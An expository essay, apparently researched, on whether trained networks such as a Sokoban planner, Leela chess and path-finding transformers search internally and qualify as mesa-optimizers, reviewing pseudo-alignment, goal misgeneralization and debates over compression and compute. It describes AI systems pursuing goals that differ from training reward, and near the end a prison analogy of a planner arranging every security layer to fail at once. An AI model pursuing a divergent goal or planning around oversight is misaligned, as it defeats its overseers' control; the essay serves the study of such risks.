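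To score lines of play, a network has to represent how a line turns out, and that representation has to affect its choice of first move. Leela's probabilities for legal chess moves aren't enough to show this, since an image classifier also gives a probability to each of its labels. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads in Leela that seem to work out the consequences of a future move, but they didn't find a representation of the line's value.

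**Elimination.** The tree model's fallback lowers the scores of leaves, so it can rule out some dead ends. Path-merging never removes a vertex from a set, and it is unclear from the analysis whether it rules out neighbours when it produces its answer.

Cohen and colleagues noticed that the head following the current vertex gives less attention to the edge it has just used. They interpret this as a way to avoid going back, which would count as elimination, but their interpretation rests on attention patterns alone. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers changed the negative activations thought to prune a route, and the pruning often stopped.

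Leela sometimes drops a winning move in its late layers. Sandmann and colleagues traced much of this apparent elimination to a general preference for safe moves. A search would drop a line because it had found a good reply for the opponent, and nobody has shown that Leela does this.

**Retargetability.** The three path-finding networks read the goal from the prompt, so changing one token gives them a new goal vertex. But the input format has no way to specify other objectives, such as avoiding a vertex or taking the longest route. The tree model was trained only on goals that were leaves, and the path-merging network only on goals reachable from the start.

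The Sokoban network is retargetable by the same standard, because its targets are part of the board. It is a one-game network in the sense that its kernels contain the rules for pushing boxes and its training rewarded only putting boxes on targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mostly represent where the targets are. Activating one of these channels at an empty square, and checking whether a route grows back from that square, would show whether the planning depends only on that representation. Even if it does, the network might be unable to pursue a goal such as keeping one box off every target.

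The chess network has no input for its goal. Steering it towards bolder moves changes how it plays but presumably not its goal of winning, so this experiment doesn't test retargetability.

The three path-finding networks have a fixed number of layers, so there is no simple way to give them more computation by running them for longer. Extra loops helped a different network, the looped transformer that Yang and colleagues trained, but only up to a point.

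Only the Sokoban network has passed this test directly. It solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move, although no amount of extra time helps on the largest zigzag levels. The evidence for chess comes from stopping the network's computation early. Leela plays much better with all its layers than with only the first ten or so, but in thousands of puzzles the later layers lose a solution that an earlier layer had found.

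### Where the definitions disagree

The path-merging network accepts any vertex as its goal, on graphs it has never seen, and its problems can represent simple proofs. It is therefore a general-purpose search if path-finding counts as a broad enough class of problems. It doesn't clearly qualify as selection, because it has no known scoring step. The Sokoban network compares routes and prunes them, so it is a fairly good example of selection, but it plays only one game, which counts against calling it general-purpose.

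This depends on how one measures a "fairly broad range" of problems. Checking whether one vertex can reach another is easy for a computer, while Sokoban levels can be as hard as any problem in a very large class. The Sokoban network is therefore more general if breadth means difficulty, but path-merging is more general if breadth means the number of different tasks that fit the format, because so many tasks can be turned into graphs. johnswentworth doesn't specify which measure applies, and the post's examples, from errands to moderating online debates, are far broader than the problems either network solves.

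The Sokoban network also fits that account of how people plan better than its small range of goals suggests. It enumerates options only after it has made the problem small by planning for each box almost separately, which leaves at most four directions to compare at a given square.

Flint's definition is the hardest to apply to networks, because the usual experiments disturb a network without showing what the disturbance changed. Activation patching succeeds when replacing an activation changes the answer, which would never happen in a network that recovered from every disturbance. But an optimizing system need not recover from every disturbance, so the successful patches in Leela don't rule out that it is one. The square-root program recovers when its estimate is overwritten, but finds another root when the 2 in its objective is replaced. A patch could likewise change a network's working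 answer or its version of the problem, and an experimenter has to know which before counting the result for or against recovery.

The Sokoban network can do this because its working answer is in the path channels. When the researchers started it with two incomplete routes, it filled in the gaps and settled on one route. Similarly, an oak that loses a branch still reaches full size, but with a different shape. So there is some evidence that the network's planning is an optimizing system whose target states are complete routes, including ones that are longer than necessary.

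All five mechanisms come close to fitting Hudson's definition, since each builds up some internal representation over several steps and ends with an output. The definition therefore can't distinguish them from one another, and it may not distinguish them from a thermostat. That is a good reason to accept Hudson's own assessment of it.

### Search as a matter of degree

These disagreements could mean that search has no sharp boundary. Demski describes a range of cases that differ in how many resources it takes to evaluate an option. If evaluation takes none, a process can try everything and output the best, while if evaluation is infeasible, it has to produce one good option, which is control. Flint likewise describes a gradual increase in robustness, from a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley to a robot that carries the ball over barriers on the way. Hudson adds that a network's forward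 pass has a limited number of steps, so it can only approximate a search of unlimited length, and it does this with heuristics, which controllers also use.

Treating search as a matter of degree lets researchers compare networks without first agreeing on a threshold for what counts as search. They could also follow one network through training and report that its routes compete more strongly than before. However, the obvious way to measure the degree of search is a poor one.

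Measuring search by the number of candidates a system evaluates would rank inefficient systems as more search-like than efficient ones. Suppose a traveller passes ten junctions with four roads onward at each, and no two routes meet again. A program that lists and scores every route evaluates 4^10, or 1,048,576, candidates. A traveller with a map of distances to the destination evaluates 40, four at each junction, and a traveller who follows signposts evaluates none. All three can arrive by the same route, but the program would count as the most search-like. Similarly, a game-playing network that learned better heuristics would count as less search-like while playing just as well or better.

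Another possible measure is how much of the work a system does while it runs, as opposed to what training or a mapmaker did beforehand. This explains why the map feels less like a search than the squaring routine, although the map evaluates more candidates. But the measure is hard to apply to a trained network. In the Sokoban network, training produced kernels that encode how boxes move, and running the network produces a plan for a particular level. Both are necessary, and nobody has a way to measure what fraction of the solution came from each.

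The comparison table suggests a further problem with using a single number, because a mechanism can rate high on one property and low on another. Path-merging does well on retargetability and badly on scoring, while chess look-ahead has two competing lines in some puzzles but no known way to change its goal. A single number would require weighting these properties, and the ranking would depend on the weights chosen.

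Treating search as a matter of degree would also give up some predictions. Someone who knows that a network runs two steps of Bellman-Ford can predict which distances it will get wrong, but can't predict anything so specific from knowing only that it is "fairly search-like". The safety argument depends on prediction too, because Hudson worries about search mainly for its ability to generalize and to find extreme solutions beyond those seen in training. A network might have one of the properties that lead to these abilities and lack the others. Path-merging, for example, accepts new goals easily, but the network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 failed at a look-ahead of 17, even though the goal was still just a vertex in the prompt.

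## Whether these networks are mesa-optimizers

The definition of a mesa-optimizer is part of an argument about risk. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to explain how training could produce a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, and their explanation needs four claims to hold:

1. Training produces networks that search internally.
2. An objective represented inside the network steers the search.
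3. That objective can differ from the base objective.
4. The search pursues its objective competently in situations that training did not cover.

A network can meet some of these conditions without the others. The argument gives no special reason to worry about a network that searches skilfully for exactly what training rewarded, or about one that has learned a wrong goal but pursues it badly.

### Compression against compute

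Varied tasks favour search in the toy model of optimization bits, and compression gives a second reason to expect it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour simple networks, and that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy because the network needs to encode only a method for finding good actions. Each step of a route through a grid maze goes in one of four directions, so it takes two bits to record. A route of 10,000 steps takes 20,000 bits, while a breadth-first search program of 500 characters takes about 4,000. A training process that selected strongly for short descriptions might produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze.

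Some later writers assume this conclusion. *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, describes three pressures, including compactness, that make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on johnswentworth's 2022 post, rejects the compression argument for current machine learning. A short program can take a very long time to run, which description length doesn't measure. Gradient descent tunes a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of arithmetic per pass. Any arithmetic the network uses to generate and compare candidates is unavailable for judging the current situation.

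The more positions Leela evaluated within one forward pass, the less computation it would have for each. A pass takes roughly 7 billion multiplications, because the network applies most of its 109 million weights at each of the 64 squares. If a position has 30 legal moves and each has 30 replies, a search that evaluated all 900 resulting positions within the pass would have fewer than 8 million multiplications for each, so each evaluation would be far cruder than one that used the whole network.

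Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training, and they conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. But a fixed limit on computation differs from a penalty, because computation within the limit isn't penalized. The path-merging network had more layers than it needed for most of its problems, and training gave it no incentive to use fewer.

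Training favours simplicity, but Vendrov thinks this means small weights rather than a short description. Weight decay, a common training technique, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A single weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.01 can have the same effect on an output, but their sums of squares are 1 and 0.01. The penalty therefore favours the hundred small weights, although they take more numbers to write down.

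Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two kinds of simplicity may nearly coincide. Bushnaq calculated that a network with fewer independent features sits in a broader region of good weight settings, and johnswentworth expects training to find broad regions more easily. Vendrov agreed that a rough equivalence would be a crux, but doubted that large networks have so many free directions. If they did, Vendrov argued, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas the practical limit is about two. Bushnaq thought that half of all directions being free would already be a lot, and that free directions need not line up with individual weights.

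johnswentworth answers the compute objection differently, by arguing that it assumes an inefficient kind of search. One search that can call itself on smaller problems is more compact than many specialized procedures. It can also use heuristics that depend on the environment but hardly on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is a useful guide between most pairs of places on a road map.

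This made Vendrov think inner procedures resembling A* were more likely than before, despite the computation they require. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument and thought the advantage of self-calling procedures applied only to recurrent networks. Vendrov also made an exception for tasks with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomized mazes.

### What training actually produced

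Path-merging fits johnswentworth's picture of search well, since it turns a distance of eight into two distances of four. But each layer has its own weights, so several layers had to learn the merging step separately, without the savings of reusing one rule. Vendrov's point about recurrent networks would lead us to expect this.

The Sokoban network is recurrent and reuses its rules. Its kernels encode how boxes move, and they work for any arrangement of targets, so they are a good example of a heuristic that depends on the environment but not the goal.

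However, researchers have found these procedures mostly on the kind of task that Vendrov made an exception for. The trees and graphs were random, and the Sokoban levels varied too much to memorize. Where a shortcut did exist, networks often learned it instead, as when Ye and colleagues' transformers learned to judge connectivity by counting edges. The evidence supports the claim that training can produce search when little else works, but it is much weaker evidence about language models, whose training text is full of regularities that could serve as shortcuts.

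In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained by plain reinforcement learning would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. The chess network Leela plays strongly in a single forward pass, and researchers have found look-ahead and parallel scoring of moves in it but no tree search. Leela doesn't cleanly test the prediction, because it learns by imitating the results of a tree search and nobody knows its full algorithm.

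Search also has to be within reach of training. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may miss a procedure that pays off only once most of its parts are in place, a problem that Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. It was not much of an obstacle in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked how strongly each short-term box channel reinforces itself ("self") and affects the channels for other directions ("cross"), and combined the two in one number:

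(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This number was about −1 early in training and reached +1 after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, with most of the change after the first 10 million. It is +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are. The jump therefore marks when the channels began to compete. The competition kept strengthening long afterwards.

### Goals that arrive in the input

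An objective function assigns a score to each possible output. For path-finding, it could give 1 to a path that ends at the goal and 0 to any other path. The tree and graph networks read the goal vertex from the prompt, and a probe can find it in the tree network's activations. But the rule that a good path ends at the goal exists only in the weights.

Large language models also seem to read goals from their input. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave 253 prompts to Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. Each prompt listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found that the outputs of 122 attention heads represented the next task before the model began to write it.

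To read it, they added these outputs to a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was under way. The answers matched the model's next task about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and over 90% of the time three tokens before the task began. When they inserted the same outputs into unfinished code in another programming language, the model carried out the task there about 87% of the time on average. These rates are somewhat generous because another language model judged the matches and gave partial ones some credit.

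The representation lasts while the model writes the code, although a transformer has no hidden state to carry it from token to token. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task description, compares it with the code written so far, and does what remains. Halfway through a task, changing what the heads read from the description could redirect the model to a different task, which supports this proposal.

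This information can also travel by routes other than the 122 heads. When the team stopped all the other heads in the upper layers from reading about the next task, the model could usually still do it. But blocking only the 122 also did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when the team blocked 250.

These results show an explicit goal that steers behaviour, which is a large part of what the argument requires, but they don't show a search or a function that scores possible programs. Also, the user wrote any goal that the model re-reads from the prompt. If such a model pursued something else, the cause would be how it reads the prompt or some other goal in its weights.

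### The claim about Sokoban

The strongest claim that a trained network is a mesa-optimizer concerns the network that plays Sokoban. FAR.AI's post about the 2024 study, *Pacing outside the box*, presented it as a clear-cut example. One reader replied that the network seemed to plan, but it wasn't clear that it would behave as a utility maximizer. After examining the weights, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They cite the network's planning process and a learned value function that differs from the training reward.

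Their case for search is fairly strong. They list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states an action leads to, a heuristic for choosing what to expand, and a value function for choosing between the resulting plans. They found at least rough counterparts to all four in the network.

The harder condition to meet is that the objective be "explicitly represented within the system". Three parts of the network could represent it. Some channels mark where the targets are, but this information comes from the board, like the goal in a path-finding prompt. The strength of the path channels determines which route the network chooses, but it scores pieces of a plan and doesn't include the step penalty. One of the network's outputs estimates future reward. This estimate is the most explicit of the three and the closest to an objective, but the network doesn't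 use it to choose a route.

The preference for short routes is the clearest problem for the claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, because that preference comes from how the plan grows. Similarly, if two fuses of different lengths lead to the same firework, the shorter one sets it off, but nothing in the fuses represents a preference for short ones. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which the system uses to choose, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its behaviour. In ordinary levels, an observer would infer that the network values short routes, and would be wrong about the mechanism.

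Whether these networks are mesa-optimizers depends largely on what it means for an objective to be "explicit". In the comments on his post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett took the word to mean that someone could easily extract the information. A commenter asked why an objective encoded in a network's weights should not count. By Barnett's definition, the Sokoban network's objective probably isn't explicit, since it took months of work and a specially prepared level to find out how the network chooses between routes. But this definition makes explicitness depend on researchers' skill and the quality of their tools. If an objective encoded in the weights counts, the Sokoban network qualifies, but so does nearly any network that behaves consistently.

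Taufeeque and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer more loosely in their conference slides, as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer, with no condition on how it represents the goal. The Sokoban network easily meets this definition, but it meets the 2019 one only if an objective can be partly implicit in the network's dynamics.

A network can be a mesa-optimizer without having a separate part that does the optimizing. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, warns against expecting to find an "optimization module" distinct from the rest of a network. Hubinger and colleagues likewise wrote that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not an agent inside it.

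A network that meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer may still reveal little about dangerous systems. The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls FAR.AI's maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that such a narrow range of goals makes the network a poor model of more capable mesa-optimizers.

### An objective without an agent

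Taufeeque and colleagues use "agentic" to distinguish their claim from a 2023 claim by von Oswald and colleagues, who argued that transformers fit a linear model to the examples in their prompt and in that sense optimize it within the forward pass.

Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers and the network has to predict y for a new x. The simplest model is y = w × x, and a standard measure of its error is

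E(w) = ½ Σ (w × xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent on this error, with step size η, is

new w = old w + η × Σ (yᵢ − old w × xᵢ) × xᵢ

With the example pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate η = 0.1 and w starting at 0, the first step of gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The next two steps give 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. For x = 3, the predictions are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. After the first step, the prediction is η × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x), a sum of the known answers weighted by how well each example matches the new one. An attention head computes a very similar sum, so each layer could take one step.

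This is a clearer case of optimization than the Sokoban network in one respect, because anyone can write down the objective. But a layer that takes these steps computes only the change in w that would lower E, and never has to compute E itself. If the error were the sum of absolute differences, the first step would be η × Σ sign(yᵢ) × xᵢ, which gives 0.3 for the same pairs. A network that had learned the squared-error rule couldn't switch to this one without new weights. On a strict reading, then, the objective isn't explicitly represented here either.

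The network also has no goal concerning the outside world. It doesn't plan or choose actions, and it searches only over the possible slopes of a line. Hubinger and colleagues' definition still includes such networks, since it allows a search over outputs of any kind, but it is hard to see how this network could be dangerous.

Engineers can also build the fitting into a network. *MesaNet* (2025) describes a language model whose layers solve a problem of this kind by conjugate gradients, an iterative method for linear equations. In a version with 400 million weights, the attention heads that retained most of the earlier text usually needed more steps to reach the required accuracy. MesaNet's designers built in its optimization, so the model isn't evidence that training produces optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in optimization could reduce the benefit of learning it.

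The table shows where researchers have located whatever each system pursues.

| System | What it pursues | Where this is | What an edit can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and graph networks | A goal vertex | In the prompt | Which vertex |
| Coding model | The next task | In the prompt, which attention heads re-read | Which task |
| Sokoban network | Boxes on targets, by the route that connects first | Targets on the board, the preference in the kernels | Which route it takes |
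| In-context regression | A small squared error | In the form of the update | The examples, but not the kind of error |
| Chess network | Unknown | Unknown | How cautious its moves are |

### Agreement in training, disagreement later

Training judges a network by its outputs, so it can't distinguish between objectives that produce the same ones. Hubinger and colleagues express this as one choice inside another, assuming for simplicity that the network acts optimally by its own objective:

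θ* = the weights θ with the highest expected O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the policy π with the highest expected O_mesa(π), where θ determines O_mesa

Training scores the policy only by the base objective, O_base. The mesa-objective, O_mesa, affects that score only through the policy it leads to.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this with an image classifier that learns "white means dog" because the rule happened to work on its training pictures. It adds that the problem can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word.

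Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective in training but not elsewhere. The Sokoban network arguably qualifies, since the reward includes a penalty for each step and the network ignores the number of steps. But the mismatch is small. A standard level is worth 14 points before step penalties, and six extra pushes reduce that by 0.6 points, or about 4%. Researchers produced the clearest example of the mismatch by writing two half-finished routes into the network's hidden state, a situation that wouldn't arise in play.

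The mismatch also affects only the route, since the network still puts the box on the target. The Sokoban network could hardly have a mismatch like that of the maze agent that seeks red things. It sees each square as a single coloured pixel, and targets are red, so "push boxes onto targets" and "push boxes onto red squares" are the same instruction. The finding is good evidence that training leaves differences in place when they barely hurt performance, but weak evidence that networks learn different goals.

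### Competence, and what controls the output

The argument also depends on the search working in new situations. These networks can handle new graphs and levels of the kind they trained on, but they begin to fail just outside that range, on longer paths and larger boards.

Evidence about language models is mixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid. Its performance depended on the difficulty of the task, but held up when the grid changed in ways that didn't affect difficulty and when the task had several goals. Probes also found a coarse map in the model of where the agent and the goal were, and the agent's moves mostly agreed with this map. Sen Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, report that models of the size they studied don't reliably keep to a goal when they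 meet an unexpected obstacle.

To make a network a mesa-optimizer, the search must also control what the network does. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's behaviour in new situations to follow its mesa-objective, because the network computes its behaviour from that objective. Leela often doesn't work this way. In thousands of puzzles, its middle layers favour a winning move and its late layers replace it with a safer one. Someone who knew the look-ahead's objective would predict the wrong move in those positions. The same arrangement could hide a bad objective or keep it from affecting behaviour, depending on whether the look-ahead or the late layers determine the output in a given situation.

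An inner search may also be just one step in a longer calculation. A language model could fit a line to some numbers in its prompt while writing a report about them, but minimizing squared error would not be its goal in any useful sense. Engineers use optimization safely in many ordinary programs, and how dangerous it is depends on the options it searches over. The path-finding networks choose among the vertices of a graph, so a wrong objective could at worst make them choose the wrong vertex. The risk argument is about systems that search over plans with serious consequences in the world.

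### Danger without search

Hubinger and colleagues were less sure of their definition than later discussion suggests. In a footnote, they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient, and say their real worry is optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives.

In-context regression is a reason to doubt that search is sufficient to make a system dangerous. Barnett argues that search isn't necessary either, using the example of people, whom the 2019 paper treats as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution. Barnett writes that when a person makes a decision, the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives, after heuristics have done most of the selection. There is also little reason to think that it compares the alternatives against an explicit objective. If people don't meet the definition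 and can still be dangerous, a system doesn't have to be a mesa-optimizer to be dangerous.

Barnett also gives the example of an agent that has to find keys to open chests. If going to the nearest key nearly always works in training, a simple network can learn that rule and follow it without comparing plans. It may then keep collecting keys where they are useless.

In a follow-up, *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett describes a simulated spacecraft that learns to land on a pad that was always red in training. Its whole policy could consist of three rules. If red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if red ground is to the right, it swaps these settings; and if red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. Given a blue pad and a red crater, the craft would steer accurately into the crater. Barnett adds that a more capable agent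 could use the same kind of outer rule to decide which of many powerful subroutines to run. Some of those subroutines could search, but the mistake would still come from the outer rule.

A tool that looks for the problem by trying to extract the objective of an internal search would find none in the three-rule lander. Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments because he thought an objective that switches between a few cases is still simple enough for researchers to find. He was more concerned about objectives that change in response to the agent's own optimization, as human ones seem to do.

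Others wanted to keep the warning without the definition of a mesa-optimizer. One of Hubinger's co-authors on the 2019 paper said its main claim was that an agent's own goals can differ from the reward that trained it, and was happy to give up the claim that such agents are well described as optimizers. A commenter suggested that people should worry about any system that pursues a different goal from the intended one, whether or not it contains an explicit search algorithm and explicit utility function.

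### Why search could still matter

Hubinger's main reply is that a system needs optimization for its abilities to be robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this. Gillen gives a reason in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, arguing that to succeed despite new obstacles, a system has to choose actions because of where they lead, which requires some model of why they lead there. He once hoped language models could be useful without an algorithm that does this, but now thinks useful superhuman abilities require one.

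Suppose a cliff stands between the spacecraft and the red crater. A craft following the three rules would hit it, because none of the rules covers cliffs. A craft that predicted the results of different flight paths would go round the cliff and reach the crater. Both craft have the same wrong goal, but only the second can pursue it in terrain that was not in its training.

Search may matter even if a system does it only occasionally. A commenter on Barnett's first post imagines a prison with five layers of security, each of which works 90% of the time. A prisoner who would only walk through an open door gets out only if all five happen to fail, a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵). A prisoner who spends one hour a day planning an escape can arrange for all five to fail together. The two behave alike for the other 23 hours, so a description that fits most of the planner's behaviour would miss the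 planning that makes escape possible.

Gillen's condition also classifies the known networks differently from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition. Path-merging has no known scoring step, so it may not be an optimizer under that definition. But it computes what lies beyond each vertex, and the choice of the next step appears to depend on the result. It can avoid dead ends in new graphs, which the three-rule lander couldn't do. The Sokoban network's kernels also predict where a push will leave a box, and its plans go around walls in new levels.

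If the path-merging network acquired the wrong goal, it could pursue that goal through unfamiliar graphs, but only over distances close to those in its training. This holds whether or not the network counts as a mesa-optimizer.
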